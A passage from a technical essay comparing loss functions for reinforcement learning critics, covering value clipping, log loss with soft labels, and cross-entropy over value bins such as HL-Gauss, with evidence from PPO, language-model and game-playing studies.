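They judged each setting mainly by the 95th percentile of its scores, which approximates the result of tuning everything else in about 20 trials. Value clipping hurt performance at every threshold, even the loosest. The harm at 0.001 is unsurprising, since a threshold that tight could almost stop a critic from learning. The scores averaged performance over all of training, so they penalized slow learning as well as poor final results, and one would expect a critic that can't move far to learn slowly. Huber loss also did worse than squared error on all five tasks.

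The same study indirectly supports the point about scale. When Andrychowicz and colleagues tested normalizing the critic's targets, they turned value clipping off because they thought the two might interact. Normalization hurt performance on the walker, although Engstrom and colleagues had found a related kind of scaling helpful there. Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest that the lack of clipping could explain the difference. If so, scaling may have helped in older PPO code partly because it made value clipping less harmful.

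*The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) matched the results of OpenAI's code on Atari games, robot control and other tasks. It includes the clip to copy that code faithfully, but cites the two earlier studies as finding no benefit or harm from it. Some anecdotal evidence supports clipping. A contributor to a PPO implementation wrote on GitHub that adding the clip made "quite a big performance difference" on the environments they tried, but the description gives no figures.

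### Language models and library defaults

There is less evidence for language models. *Back to Basics* (2024) trained models on human preferences using PPO, with and without clipping, and turned off the policy clip and the value clip together. The reward curves barely changed. Clipping had affected less than 5 percent of the loss on average, which suggests that the policy was changing slowly between batches. The experiment can't separate the effects of the two clips, but neither seems to have been essential. As of 2026, no published experiment appears to isolate value clipping in language-model training.

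One reason to expect value clipping to have a smaller effect on language models than on robots is that the critic gets fewer updates per batch. Andrychowicz and colleagues' default settings made ten passes over 2,048 steps in minibatches of 64, or 320 updates per batch. Huang and colleagues made four. A critic is far less likely to leave the allowed range in four updates, especially at Huang and colleagues' learning rate of 0.000003, a hundredth of the robot default. The robot results are therefore good evidence that PPO works without the clip, but weaker evidence that the clip would harm a language model.

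Software libraries differ in their defaults. In TorchRL, a reinforcement learning library from PyTorch, value clipping is off by default. If the user turns it on without setting a threshold, TorchRL uses the policy's threshold, which causes the mismatch in units described above. The PPO loss in torchtune, PyTorch's library for training language models, has a separate clipping range for the critic, and its documentation cites OpenAI's PPO code and a reimplementation of the 2019 preference-training code. OpenDILab's function uses a default threshold of 0.2, as Huang and colleagues did. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents plain squared error as the usual critic loss and clipping as an addition in some implementations.

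These defaults can distort comparisons between losses. A squared-error baseline with a tight clip and large rewards may learn slowly because of the clip, so a new loss could beat it without being better than unclipped squared error. Researchers can check for this with little extra compute by turning the clip off or trying several thresholds.

### Clipping the update and bounding the output

With value clipping, moving a prediction beyond a set distance from its old value, whatever that was, doesn't reduce the loss further. This is easy to confuse with bounding the critic's output, as the scaled arctangent does, which limits the prediction itself.

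Suppose rewards are 0 or 1 and a critic with a linear output has an old prediction of 1.3. With a threshold of 0.2, the clip's range is 1.1 to 1.5, which is above every possible value. Once the prediction falls below 1.1, a target of 0 or 1 no longer lowers it, so clipping can delay its return to a possible value. An output bounded between 0 and 1 can't reach 1.3, but it can still jump from 0.5 to 0.9 within one batch.

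Value clipping can produce a zero gradient, and a saturated output can produce a near-zero one. The clip's zero gradient ends with the next batch, when the critic's latest prediction becomes the new centre of the range, but a saturated output keeps its tiny gradient from batch to batch.

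## The case for Bernoulli likelihood

With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the return from a prefix is 1 with probability $p$, where $p$ is the prefix's value, and 0 otherwise. This is a Bernoulli distribution, and its negative log-likelihood is log loss. Log loss also fixes the saturation problem that squared error has with a bounded output.

If the critic outputs $v$, it gives the observed return $G$ a probability of

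$$v^{G}(1-v)^{1-G}$$

which is $v$ for a success and $1-v$ for a failure. The likelihood of a set of outcomes is the product of these probabilities, and maximum likelihood training looks for the predictions that make it largest. Suppose four attempts at the half-written solution give one success and three failures. The likelihood of that sequence is 0.105 if the critic outputs 0.25, and 0.038 if it outputs 0.6. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, and each attempt then contributes

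$$\ell(v,G) = -G\log v - (1-G)\log(1-v)$$

The Bernoulli negative log-likelihood is binary cross-entropy, or log loss. Averaged over the policy's possible continuations, its derivative with respect to the predicted value $v$ is $(v-p)/(v(1-v))$, where $p$ is the success probability. The derivative is negative when $v$ is below $p$ and positive when it is above, so log loss, like squared error, is lowest at $v=p$. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), which trains a small network on a language model's hidden states, proves that log loss applied at every prefix recovers the value function if the network can represent it.

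*DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions* (Berzal, 2025) shows that squared error is also a maximum likelihood loss, for targets with Gaussian noise of constant variance. But a binary outcome with success probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.0099 at $p = 0.01$. Constant variance is therefore a poor assumption when some prefixes are nearly hopeless or nearly certain to succeed. The mismatch doesn't move the minimum, but it affects how training approaches it.

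### Correcting a confident mistake

Critics trained with log loss usually pass their linear output $z$, called the logit, through a sigmoid, $v = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The slope of the sigmoid is $v(1-v)$, which cancels the denominator in the derivative of log loss but not in that of squared error:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z} = v-G \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial z}(v-G)^2 = 2(v-G)\,v(1-v)$$

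For an attempt that succeeds, the gradients are:

| Prediction | Log loss, sigmoid | Squared error, sigmoid | Squared error, linear output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | -0.50 | -0.25 | -1.00 |
| 0.1 | -0.90 | -0.16 | -1.80 |
| 0.01 | -0.99 | -0.02 | -1.98 |

A linear critic can predict impossible values, such as a probability of success above 1. A sigmoid output prevents this, but with squared error its gradient shrinks toward zero when the prediction is confidently wrong. Log loss avoids that problem because its gradient with respect to the logit grows with the error.

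This helps most on hard tasks. If a critic outputs 0.01 for a prefix whose true value is 0.1, the average gradient is -0.09 with log loss and -0.0018 with squared error and a sigmoid, a fiftyfold difference. An optimizer such as Adam can scale up all the gradients together, but it can't increase the weight of such prefixes relative to the rest of the batch.

This result depends on the sigmoid. With the scaled arctangent that Qi and colleagues used, log loss would give a gradient of only about -0.03 for a success predicted at 0.01, because the arctangent's slope shrinks faster than the sigmoid's near the ends of the range. Berzal describes two natural pairs: a sigmoid with log loss, and a linear output with squared error. With either pair, once the output layer has converged, the average prediction on the training data equals the observed success rate. A sigmoid with squared error doesn't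 guarantee this.

A large gradient on the logit also doesn't mean a large jump in the prediction. Raising the logit by 0.99 would increase a prediction of 0.01 to only about 0.026, so a single lucky success doesn't make the critic's prediction far too high.

### Errors at the ends of the range

The losses also disagree about which small errors matter. Close to the true probability, the average log loss exceeds its minimum by about

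$$\frac{(v-p)^2}{2p(1-p)}$$

while squared error exceeds its minimum by $(v-p)^2$. Log loss therefore multiplies a squared error by 2 when success is an even chance and by about 50 when $p$ is 0.01 or 0.99. The approximation holds only for errors much smaller than $p$ and $1-p$, but the pattern is the same for larger ones. Predicting 0.02 when the truth is 0.01 costs 0.0031 in log loss, and predicting 0.51 when the truth is 0.5 costs 0.0002. Squared error charges 0.0001 for both.

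If the critic can't fit every prefix well, this weighting determines where it makes its errors. It's not clear that this helps policy training. At $\lambda = 1$, the advantage is $G-V$, and an error of 0.01 in $V$ adds 0.0001 to the mean squared advantage whatever the true probability is. Squared error measures exactly this increase, so it is the right measure for a critic that only supplies a baseline.

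The case for log loss is stronger when the critic has to compare steps. If the policy solves a problem with probability 0.01, a step that raises this to 0.02 doubles the expected number of successes. Searching over candidate steps, or training a policy with a small $\lambda$, requires a critic that can distinguish 0.02 from 0.01.

### Several attempts from the same prefix

If the policy continues one prefix $n$ times and succeeds $k$ times, the likelihood is binomial:

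$$\binom{n}{k}v^k(1-v)^{n-k}$$

The first factor doesn't depend on $v$. Taking the negative logarithm and dividing by $n$ leaves

$$-\frac{k}{n}\log v-\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)\log(1-v)$$

This is binary cross-entropy with a soft label, $k/n$, in place of a hard label of 0 or 1. It equals the average of the $n$ hard-label losses, so the benefit comes from the extra continuations rather than from the soft label itself. For the half-written solution, whose true value is 0.25, the standard deviation is 0.43 for a single outcome and 0.11 for the average of 16 outcomes.

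Dividing the number of successes by $n$ discards the number of attempts. One success in two attempts and eight in sixteen both give a label of 0.5, although the larger sample should get eight times the weight. Even a label from 16 attempts can be misleading, since a prefix with a 5 percent chance of success gets a label of exactly 0 about 44 percent of the time.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models*, used soft labels to train the critic in Direct Advantage Policy Optimization, which shares an acronym with the critic-free DAPO but is unrelated to it. The base model wrote 128 solutions to each of 7,500 mathematics problems, and the team kept six per problem, with as even a mix of right and wrong as possible. The base model then completed each kept solution 16 times from every line break, and the share of correct completions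 became the critic's target. If each prefix had instead inherited the outcome of its selected solution, the even mix would have made hard problems look much easier than they were.

Liu and colleagues finished training the critic before they trained the policy. They computed a candidate step's advantage as the critic's value after that step minus the average value after all the candidates. This calculation uses no final reward, so any error in the critic directly affects the policy's training. To limit this effect, they trained only on prefixes where the values of the best and worst candidates differed by at least 0.1. Accuracy on the MATH test set rose by 1 to 8 points across seven models. They chose log loss for the critic because the value is a probability, and did not compare it with squared error.

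*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) also trained critics with log loss on soft labels and computed each step's advantage as the difference between consecutive predictions. Critics trained to predict the advantages directly failed to learn which steps affected correctness.

*Trust the Critic More* (Wen, Bailey et al., 2026) uses the language model itself as the critic, which writes its estimate as one of eleven numbers from 0 to 1. The critic learns by ordinary next-token prediction, and its target is the average result of a group of continuations, rounded to the nearest tenth. Averaging is essential because the critic outputs its single most likely answer. If it were trained on individual outcomes, it would output 0 for the half-written solution, since three in four attempts fail. Rounding turns an average of 0.04 into 0, which removes the rare successes that log loss would otherwise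 emphasize.

Hard labels let the same amount of compute cover more prefixes. In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) took 14 partial solutions per problem, cut each at four random points and generated one completion from each cut. After filtering, they had 2.5 million completions, and they labeled every token in a completion with that completion's final outcome. Because each completion provides only one outcome, they averaged the loss within each completion before averaging across completions. Otherwise, a 10,000-token completion would count 25 times as much as a 400-token one.

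Hard labels don't show the probability behind them. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Always Tell Me The Odds* that this makes calibration hard to achieve and to measure. A soft label computed from many continuations of a prefix can be compared directly with the critic's prediction at that prefix.

### Who uses which loss

Two well-known early value models used squared error, even though their labels were binary. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), which introduced the GSM8K dataset, trained a verifier to predict after every token whether a solution would be correct. Its output was a scaled and shifted logit, trained with squared error. Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, also used a linear output and squared error, and proved that the best prediction for a partial solution is its probability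 of reaching a correct answer. So a model that predicts success probabilities was not necessarily trained with log loss.

Go programs also differ in their choice of loss. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 program, trained its value output with squared error on results of +1 for a win and -1 for a loss. It used a hyperbolic tangent to keep the output between those limits, so it had the same vanishing gradient as a sigmoid with squared error. It still played far better than any human, so saturation evidently doesn't prevent strong play when data are plentiful. KataGo, an open-source program, predicts separate probabilities for a win, a loss and no result, and trains them with cross-entropy.

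Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, predicts the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. If a draw counts as half a win, a certain draw and a position with a 50% chance each of a win and a loss both have a value of 0.5, but the three outputs distinguish them. The model in *Value-Guided Search* similarly predicts whether a solution will be correct, incorrect or unfinished, and uses the probability of "correct" as the value. Up to half of the base model's responses are unfinished because they hit the length limit.

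### Direct comparisons

When the training data are fixed, the choice of loss seems to matter little. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* reports that replacing squared error with cross-entropy had a negligible effect. *MASPRM* (2025) compared the two for outcome reward models that guided a tree search on four datasets. Cross-entropy scored 0.6 to 0.8 points higher with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.0 to 0.8 points higher with a 7-billion-parameter one. The squared-error version used targets of -1 and +1, so the two losses also differed in scale. Both studies measured how often the selected answer was right. That depends mainly on the order of the scores, so the studies could easily have missed an improvement in the probabilities.

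The results for PPO conflict. Log loss improved PPO in the *TPPO* experiments of Wang and colleagues, but *SPPO* (2026) found no benefit from the same change. Both of its token-level PPO runs became unstable and were stopped after 500 steps. This shows that log loss doesn't stabilize every PPO setup, but it is little evidence about which loss is better in a setup that works. Biased targets or a poor starting point, which caused the collapse in Yuan and colleagues' experiments, would harm a critic under either loss. In *Start Classifying*, where the baseline was stable, the policy trained with a two-bin critic of success or failure solved more problems at least once in 256 attempts than the policy trained with a squared-error critic, but its average accuracy was slightly lower.

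In these comparisons, switching to log loss usually also bounds the critic's output, and the bound alone helped in Qi and colleagues' experiments. A critic with a sigmoid output and squared error would be the natural control.

The closest test to that control is another by Wang and colleagues. They kept their own critic, which builds each prediction as a running total, but switched its loss from log loss to squared error. Performance deteriorated early and stayed well below the other versions, including standard PPO. If the running total still passed through a sigmoid, saturation is a plausible cause, because a total over thousands of tokens can drift far from zero. The result is good evidence that their critic needs log loss, but an ordinary critic may not need it.

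Outside language models, *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2025) found that cross-entropy can outperform squared error when the value is a weighted sum of fixed features. The paper supports this with an analysis of how far the learned policy falls short of the best one.

### Mislabelled outcomes

The main objection to log loss is that it treats wrong labels as correct. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* acknowledges that a checker that looks only at the final answer will accept a solution that reached it by faulty reasoning. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts 2 percent of failures. Prefixes with a true success rate of 1 percent then get a success label about 3 percent of the time, and both log loss and squared error have their minimum at about 0.03. Under RLVR this is the correct value, because the policy's reward comes from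 the same checker. It's an error only if someone uses the critic to judge whether solutions are actually correct.

Log loss responds more strongly than squared error to a surprising label. When a critic outputs 0.01 and the label is a success, the gradient of log loss with respect to the logit is about fifty times that of squared error with a sigmoid. The larger gradient helps correct a serious underestimate if the success is real, but does more harm if the label is wrong. Neither loss distinguishes a rare success from a checker's mistake, so the better choice depends on which is more common in the data.

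The gradient of log loss with respect to the logit never exceeds 1 in size, so one bad label can't cause an enormous update through the output layer, even though the loss itself has no upper limit. A prediction of 0.999 for a failed attempt gives a log loss of 6.9, while squared error can't exceed 1 for predictions between 0 and 1.

Memorization is a more serious danger. If a network can separate every success in its training data from every failure, log loss keeps falling as the predictions approach 1 and 0, and no finite logit reaches the minimum. A prefix with a true value of 0.25 may then get a prediction near 0 or 1, depending on how its one attempt ended. A network trained with squared error and a linear output can also memorize outcomes, but the loss doesn't push its output past 0 or 1.

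Training on each outcome only a few times reduces the risk. The GSM8K verifiers and the critic from Liu and colleagues were each trained for a single pass over their data, and PPO regularly replaces old responses with new ones. Soft labels also help, because even a network that memorizes a label of 4/16 will predict 0.25.

### Rewards that are not binary

The other objection is that many returns aren't coin tosses. An agent may earn partial credit, and bootstrapped targets are fractions even when the final reward is 0 or 1. But log loss works for any return with known limits. We can rescale the return to

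$$y=\frac{G-R_{\min}}{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}$$

and use $y$ as a soft label. An agent that passes 37 of 100 tests gets a label of 0.37. Because log loss is linear in its label, its average over many attempts depends only on the average label, and its minimum is at the mean return, as with squared error.

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) interprets $y$ as the probability that an attempt succeeds. Randomly drawing success or failure with this probability would leave the expected return unchanged, but training the critic on $y$ itself avoids the noise that the draw would add.

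Bootstrapped targets also stay between 0 and 1 if the only reward comes at the end and the critic's predictions are in that range, because each target is then a weighted average of later predictions and the final reward. For rewards of -1 and +1, Berzal derives an equivalent loss with a hyperbolic tangent in place of the sigmoid.

With partial credit, the statistical argument for the weighting no longer holds. Among returns between 0 and 1 with mean $p$, a return that is always either 0 or 1 has the largest variance, $p(1-p)$. Partial credit usually varies less. If every attempt from some prefix passes exactly half the tests, the return is always 0.5, yet log loss gives errors there the same low weight as if the return were 0 or 1 with equal probability. The logged loss is also harder to interpret, because it is still 0.69 when the critic correctly outputs 0.5 for that prefix.

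Returns must also stay within the chosen limits. A per-token penalty for drifting from the starting model can push the return below any limit chosen in advance, and log loss has no minimum when a label is outside the range. With a label of -0.2, for example, the loss decreases without bound as the prediction approaches 0. Designers can clip such labels, which biases the values, or move the penalty from the reward into the policy's loss. Squared error with a linear output needs neither adjustment.

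## The case for cross-entropy over value bins

Log loss trains a critic to predict a distribution over two outcomes. To extend this to returns of any size, the critic can predict weights for many value bins and train with cross-entropy, the loss used for classifiers and language models. The advantage calculation uses only the weighted mean of the bins, but neural networks, especially large ones, often learn that number better this way than by regression.

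### From a number to bin weights

The designer first chooses a range from $v_{\min}$ to $v_{\max}$ and cuts it into $m$ equal bins with centres $z_1$ to $z_m$. The critic's last layer outputs one logit per bin, and a softmax turns the logits into positive weights $p_i$ that sum to 1. The predicted value is their weighted mean. For training, the scalar target $y$ must also become a set of weights $c_i$, and the loss compares the two sets:

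$$V(s)=\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i z_i \qquad\qquad L=-\sum_{i=1}^{m} c_i\log p_i$$

This loss, averaged over many attempts, is lowest when the predicted weights equal the average target weights. If each target's weights have mean $y$, the mean of the best predicted weights is the expected return, which is also the best prediction under squared error.

Suppose the range is 0 to 1, there are five bins, and the target is 0.6. Three common ways of setting the target weights give:

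| Bin centre | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Two-hot | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 |
| HL-Gauss, $\sigma=0.15$ | 0.004 | 0.088 | 0.410 | 0.410 | 0.088 | 0.598 |

A one-hot target puts all the weight on the bin that contains $y$. Here 0.6 is on the boundary between two bins, so either choice is wrong by 0.1, half a bin width. *Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay et al., 2024) warns that these rounding errors compound when the critic bootstraps.

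A two-hot target avoids the error by splitting the weight between the two nearest centres:

$$c_i=\frac{z_{i+1}-y}{z_{i+1}-z_i} \qquad\qquad c_{i+1}=\frac{y-z_i}{z_{i+1}-z_i}$$

The nearer centre gets the larger weight. For centres at 0.5 and 0.7, a target of 0.55 puts a weight of 0.75 on 0.5 and 0.25 on 0.7, which gives a mean of 0.55. The formula printed in *Stop Regressing* swaps the two weights, which would give a mean of 0.65. *Investigating the Histogram Loss in Regression* (Imani, Luedemann and colleagues, 2024) gives the weights correctly.

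HL-Gauss comes from Imani and White (2018), in *Improving Regression Performance with Distributional Losses*. It draws a Gaussian curve with mean $y$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ and gives each bin the area under its part of the curve. If bin $i$ runs from $l_i$ to $r_i$, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

$$c_i=\frac{1}{Z}\left[\Phi\left(\frac{r_i-y}{\sigma}\right)-\Phi\left(\frac{l_i-y}{\sigma}\right)\right]$$

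where $Z$ is the area inside the whole range, so that the weights sum to 1. In the example, about 0.4 percent of the curve is above 1 and drops out, which is why the mean is 0.598.

The smoothing makes the loss depend on the order of the bins. Suppose one critic outputs weights of 0.02, 0.09, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.09, and another outputs the same weights with the first two exchanged, which puts more weight on the bin farthest from the target. The two-hot loss is 0.92 for both critics because it depends only on the two bins with weight 0.40. The HL-Gauss loss is 1.19 for the first critic and 1.32 for the second.

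With only two bins, centred on 0 and 1, the two-hot target is the soft label used in log loss, so cross-entropy over the bins is identical to log loss.

### Choosing the range, the bins and sigma

The range is the hardest choice. If it is too narrow, the critic can't represent the largest returns, and if it is too wide, each bin covers so many different returns that fine distinctions disappear. Imani and colleagues prove a bound that shows the cost of width:

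$$(\bar{y}-V)^2 \le 2M^2\, D$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the mean of the target weights, $M$ is the largest absolute value in the range, and $D$ is the amount by which the cross-entropy exceeds its minimum. The factor $2M^2$ is 2 for a range of 0 to 1 and 20,000 for a range of -100 to 100, so the same training loss puts a much looser bound on the error in the predicted value when the range is wider.

In *Learning the Supports for Categorical Critic in Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Osa and Harada (2026) trained the limits of the range along with the critic. Their loss penalizes both a wide range and a range that cuts off too much of the Gaussian. Without the penalty on width, the range grew without limit, because the cross-entropy is zero when the range is so wide that every target is in the same bin. They tested the method on 11 simulated control tasks against HL-Gauss with a fixed range of -100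 to 100. It did about as well on most tasks and better on some of the humanoid ones. On some tasks the best range widened as the policy improved and its returns grew, so no fixed range suited the whole run. RLVR doesn't have this problem, because the returns are always 0 or 1.

The bin count and $\sigma$ need less care. In Imani and colleagues' regression tests, results hardly changed with more than 30 bins, or when $\sigma$ varied between half a bin width and four bin widths. They recommend 100 bins and a $\sigma$ of two bin widths. Farebrother and colleagues use 0.75 bin widths, as in the example above, which spreads most of the weight over about six bins when there are enough of them. When they varied the number of bins on Atari games, the best $\sigma$ stayed about the same, which suggests choosing $\sigma$ as a distance in value rather than as a multiple of the bin width.

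HL-Gauss is biased near the ends of the range because much of the Gaussian falls outside it, which shifts the mean of the remaining part inwards. With the five bins above, a target of 1 becomes a distribution with mean 0.862, and a target of 0 becomes one with mean 0.138. Under RLVR, every Monte Carlo target is either 0 or 1, the two ends of the range. A critic that fitted these targets perfectly would output 0.319 for the half-written solution, whose true value is 0.25.

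More bins shrink the bias. At the ends of the range, it is about 0.7 bin widths when $\sigma$ is 0.75 bin widths, so with 51 bins the same critic would output 0.257. Padding the range removes most of the remaining bias. Imani and colleagues extend the range by three $\sigma$ on each side. With their other settings, 88 of the 100 bins cover the returns from 0 to 1, and the full range runs from about -0.07 to 1.07. The critic can then again predict values slightly outside the possible range. Two-hot targets need no padding if the outermost bin centres are exactly 0 and 1. Ayoub and colleagues instead suggest reparameterizing the cross-entropy so that it recovers the mean of a continuous target accurately.

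### Why the loss may be easier to minimize

The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the logit of bin $i$ is $p_i-c_i$. The absolute values of these gradients add up to at most 2, however large the returns are, whereas the gradient of squared error with a linear output is unbounded.

A softmax output doesn't bring this benefit by itself. If the critic has the same bins but trains with squared error on their mean, the gradient for bin $i$ is

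$$2(V-y)\,p_i\,(z_i-V)$$

and it nearly vanishes for any bin with little weight. Suppose the critic puts 0.99 of its weight on the bin at 0.1, spreads the rest evenly, and then meets a target of 0.9. For the bin at 0.9, squared error gives a gradient of -0.003 and cross-entropy with a two-hot target gives -0.998. This is the saturation problem of a sigmoid with squared error, and cross-entropy solves it in the same way.

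Imani and White tested HL-Gauss on ordinary regression, where the targets are fixed and there is no policy. One task was to predict the position of a CT image in a patient's body from 385 features. The average absolute error on test data was 0.090 with HL-Gauss and 0.191 with squared error. They suspected that predicting a distribution forces a network to learn better features, so they froze the features learned with each loss and retrained only the last layer with the other loss. Squared error did much worse with the HL-Gauss features than with its own. When both losses used the same random, frozen features, the error with HL-Gauss was still less than a third of the error with squared error. They concluded that the advantage came from easier optimization.

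Imani and colleagues later illustrated this by fitting sine waves. HL-Gauss learned fast oscillations more quickly than squared error, even after they tuned the learning rate for each loss. Adding 10 to every target slowed learning with squared error but did not affect HL-Gauss. Fitting fast changes matters for language models because the true value can drop sharply at a single wrong step, as it did in the *TPPO* measurements.

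Other results from the same study are less favourable to HL-Gauss. On a repeat of the CT task, the error was 0.176 with ordinary squared error, 0.122 with squared error applied to the mean of a softmax, and 0.098 with HL-Gauss. The softmax output layer may therefore account for more than half of HL-Gauss's gain, though the runs varied a lot. In time-series forecasting, the results depended on the architecture. HL-Gauss beat squared error on all four data sets with one type of recurrent network but lost badly on all four with a linear model. With a transformer, the architecture of most language models, HL-Gauss had a higher average error than squared error on all four, but the difference was clear on only one.

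### From MuZero to *Stop Regressing*

Reinforcement learning adopted value bins before anyone had explained why they helped. DeepMind's MuZero (2020), which learned to plan in board games and Atari games without being given their rules, used squared error for board games, where the result is always between -1 and 1. Atari scores vary far more, and for them MuZero used two-hot targets over 601 bins, one for each whole number from -300 to 300. It first compressed the returns with

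$$h(x)=\mathrm{sign}(x)\left(\sqrt{|x|+1}-1\right)+0.001x$$

so that a return of 100 became about 9.15, with a weight of 0.85 on bin 9 and 0.15 on bin 10, and a return of 10,000 became about 109. The critic's mean was a mean of compressed returns, which MuZero then expanded again. This undervalues gambles. An even chance of 0 or 10,000 is worth 5,000, but averaging the compressed returns and expanding the result gives about 2,800.

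Several later systems copied the two-hot loss, but Farebrother and colleagues note that the work on those systems included no analysis of it. They replaced squared error with HL-Gauss in a series of existing methods and left the rest of each method mostly unchanged.

| Task | Value network | Reported gain from HL-Gauss |
|---|---|---|
| Atari, one game at a time | Mixture of experts | About 30 percent |
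| Atari, one network for many games or variants | ResNets of up to 80 million parameters | 1.8 to 2.1 times the score |
| Wordle | Transformer, 125 million | 40 percent |
| Simulated robot grasping | Transformer, 60 million | 67 percent higher peak performance |
| Chess without search | Transformer, 270 million | 70 percent, measured on the gap to the teacher engine |

The basic comparison used a deep Q-network, which predicts the value of each available action and usually takes the best one. HL-Gauss beat squared error on about three quarters of 60 Atari games, and by at least 10 percent on half. It also did better than C51, a critic that learns the whole distribution of returns. Two-hot targets did worse than squared error, so cross-entropy over bins isn't enough without the smoothing.

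The gains were often larger for larger networks. When one network learned 63 variants of the game Asteroids, squared error became much worse as the network grew beyond a medium size, while HL-Gauss kept improving slightly. A network that learned 40 games from recorded play showed a similar pattern, although each configuration had only one run because of the cost.

In the Wordle test, a transformer learned from recorded games and then had to finish a partly played game with its next guess. In the robot test, the task was to pick up 17 kinds of kitchen object, and the training data were 500,000 successful and failed attempts. Both tests compared HL-Gauss with squared error. In the chess test, a network learned to copy the move values of the chess engine Stockfish from 10 million games. On 10,000 puzzles, it nearly matched the program AlphaZero running 400 search simulations per move. This test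 compared HL-Gauss with one-hot targets, because earlier work had already found those better than squared error, so the result is evidence for smoothing rather than for classification over regression. Since Stockfish's values were fixed, the benefit of smoothing doesn't depend on bootstrapping.

### What the diagnostic tests found

Farebrother and colleagues trained a softmax over bins with squared error, a control that most comparisons of losses lack. On Atari it did no better than ordinary squared error, so neither the bounded output nor the extra parameters explain cross-entropy's gain there. Qi and colleagues, by contrast, found that bounding the output helped a squared-error critic for language models. The Atari range of -10 to 10 may have been too loose to rule out many bad predictions, whereas the range of 0 to 1 under RLVR is exact.

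Noise was one suspected reason for cross-entropy's advantage over squared error. When Farebrother and colleagues added random amounts to the rewards in recorded Atari games, HL-Gauss degraded more slowly than squared error. But the added amounts were never negative, so they also raised the average return, and the test doesn't fully separate the effect of noise from that of larger targets.

They also varied the randomness of the games. Their standard setup repeats the previous action 25 percent of the time, whatever the agent chooses. HL-Gauss did better than squared error with this randomness and about as well without it. One figure caption mistakenly places the advantage in the deterministic games. The main Atari experiment supports the text instead, since it used the random setting and HL-Gauss won.

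The third possible cause was that targets change during training. The researchers trained a network to predict a number from an image, and every 5,000 steps they added 8 to all the targets and changed the function behind them. The squared-error network fitted each new set more slowly, whereas the networks trained on bins reached about the same error each time. The researchers then compared Q-learning and SARSA on recorded Atari play. Q-learning builds its targets from the action that currently looks best, so the targets change whenever the critic does. SARSA uses the action that the recorded player took, so it evaluates one fixed policy. Most of HL-Gauss's advantage disappeared with SARSA.

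Finally, they froze each trained network's features and trained a new linear layer on them from scratch to play the games. Features from HL-Gauss worked best. Imani and White had found no such benefit in ordinary regression, so the better features may result from coping with noisy, moving targets rather than from the loss itself.

### Values of very different sizes

Squared error's sensitivity to reward scale is a particular weakness when one critic is trained on many tasks, because the tasks with the largest returns dominate training. Cross-entropy has the same limit on the gradient for every task.

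In *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical*, Nauman, Cygan and colleagues (2025) used cross-entropy to train critics of up to 1 billion parameters. They trained and tested them on 283 simulated tasks, including walking, handling objects and Atari games. They divided each task's rewards by the highest return achieved so far, so one range of bins would fit every task. On nine humanoid tasks, squared error with the same kind of rescaling still did worse than cross-entropy. But about 60 percent of the improvement came from the larger, carefully normalized network, and the rest came from the loss and a learned description of each task combined. They also computed their targets as in C51 rather than HL-Gauss.

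By 2026 categorical critics had become common in simulated control, according to *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026). But on two of the 11 tasks that Chang and colleagues tried, a hopping robot and a finger turning an object, HL-Gauss was no better than squared error or did worse, whether its range was fixed or learned.

A more extreme case is branch and bound, an algorithm for optimization problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. It repeatedly chooses a variable and splits the problem in two. The splits form a tree, and good choices keep it small. In *A Markov Decision Process for Variable Selection in Branch & Bound* (2025), Strang, Alès and colleagues trained a network to predict, for each choice, the negative of the number of nodes still to come. These values ranged from -2 to about -1,000,000. Equal bins would have put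 nearly all small trees in the same bin, so they used a logarithmic scale with bin centres at successive powers of two, and 18 bins were enough.

On set-covering problems, removing HL-Gauss increased the average tree size from 158.9 to 175.8 nodes with one-step bootstrapped targets, and from 152.3 to 172.3 with three-step targets. Part of HL-Gauss's advantage may come from the logarithmic scale, because the paper's squared-error loss uses the raw number of nodes.

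Smoothing on the logarithmic scale can inflate the estimates. Strang and colleagues smooth each target on that scale but average the bins in actual nodes, so a bin one step above the target adds more nodes than a bin one step below removes. With their $\sigma$ of 0.75 bins, a target of 1,024 nodes becomes a distribution with a mean of about 1,196. Overestimating every tree by 17 percent doesn't change which choice looks best, but with bootstrapped targets the error can build up from one level of the tree to the next. MuZero averages the bins first and expands the result afterwards, which avoids this error for a single target but undervalues gambles.

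### Right-or-wrong rewards

The argument for many bins is weaker under RLVR with Monte Carlo targets, because there are only two possible targets, a distribution concentrated near 1 for a success and one concentrated near 0 for a failure. For the half-written solution, the ideal critic outputs a mixture of a quarter of the first and three quarters of the second, which leaves the middle bins almost empty. This mixture depends only on the probability of success, which a two-bin critic trained with log loss can represent just as well. Any benefit from more bins must therefore come from how they affect training.

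Language-model PPO also meets only some of the conditions under which HL-Gauss did best on Atari. The outcomes are noisy and the policy keeps changing, but the values stay between 0 and 1, and PPO's critic evaluates the current policy, which is closer to SARSA than to Q-learning. *Start Classifying* nevertheless applied HL-Gauss to it, changing only the critic's output layer and loss. With bootstrapped targets or partial credit, the middle bins do receive weight. A critic with many bins can then distinguish a prefix that always earns about half the credit from one that earns either full credit or none, although PPO's advantage uses only the mean.

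## The case for learning the whole return distribution

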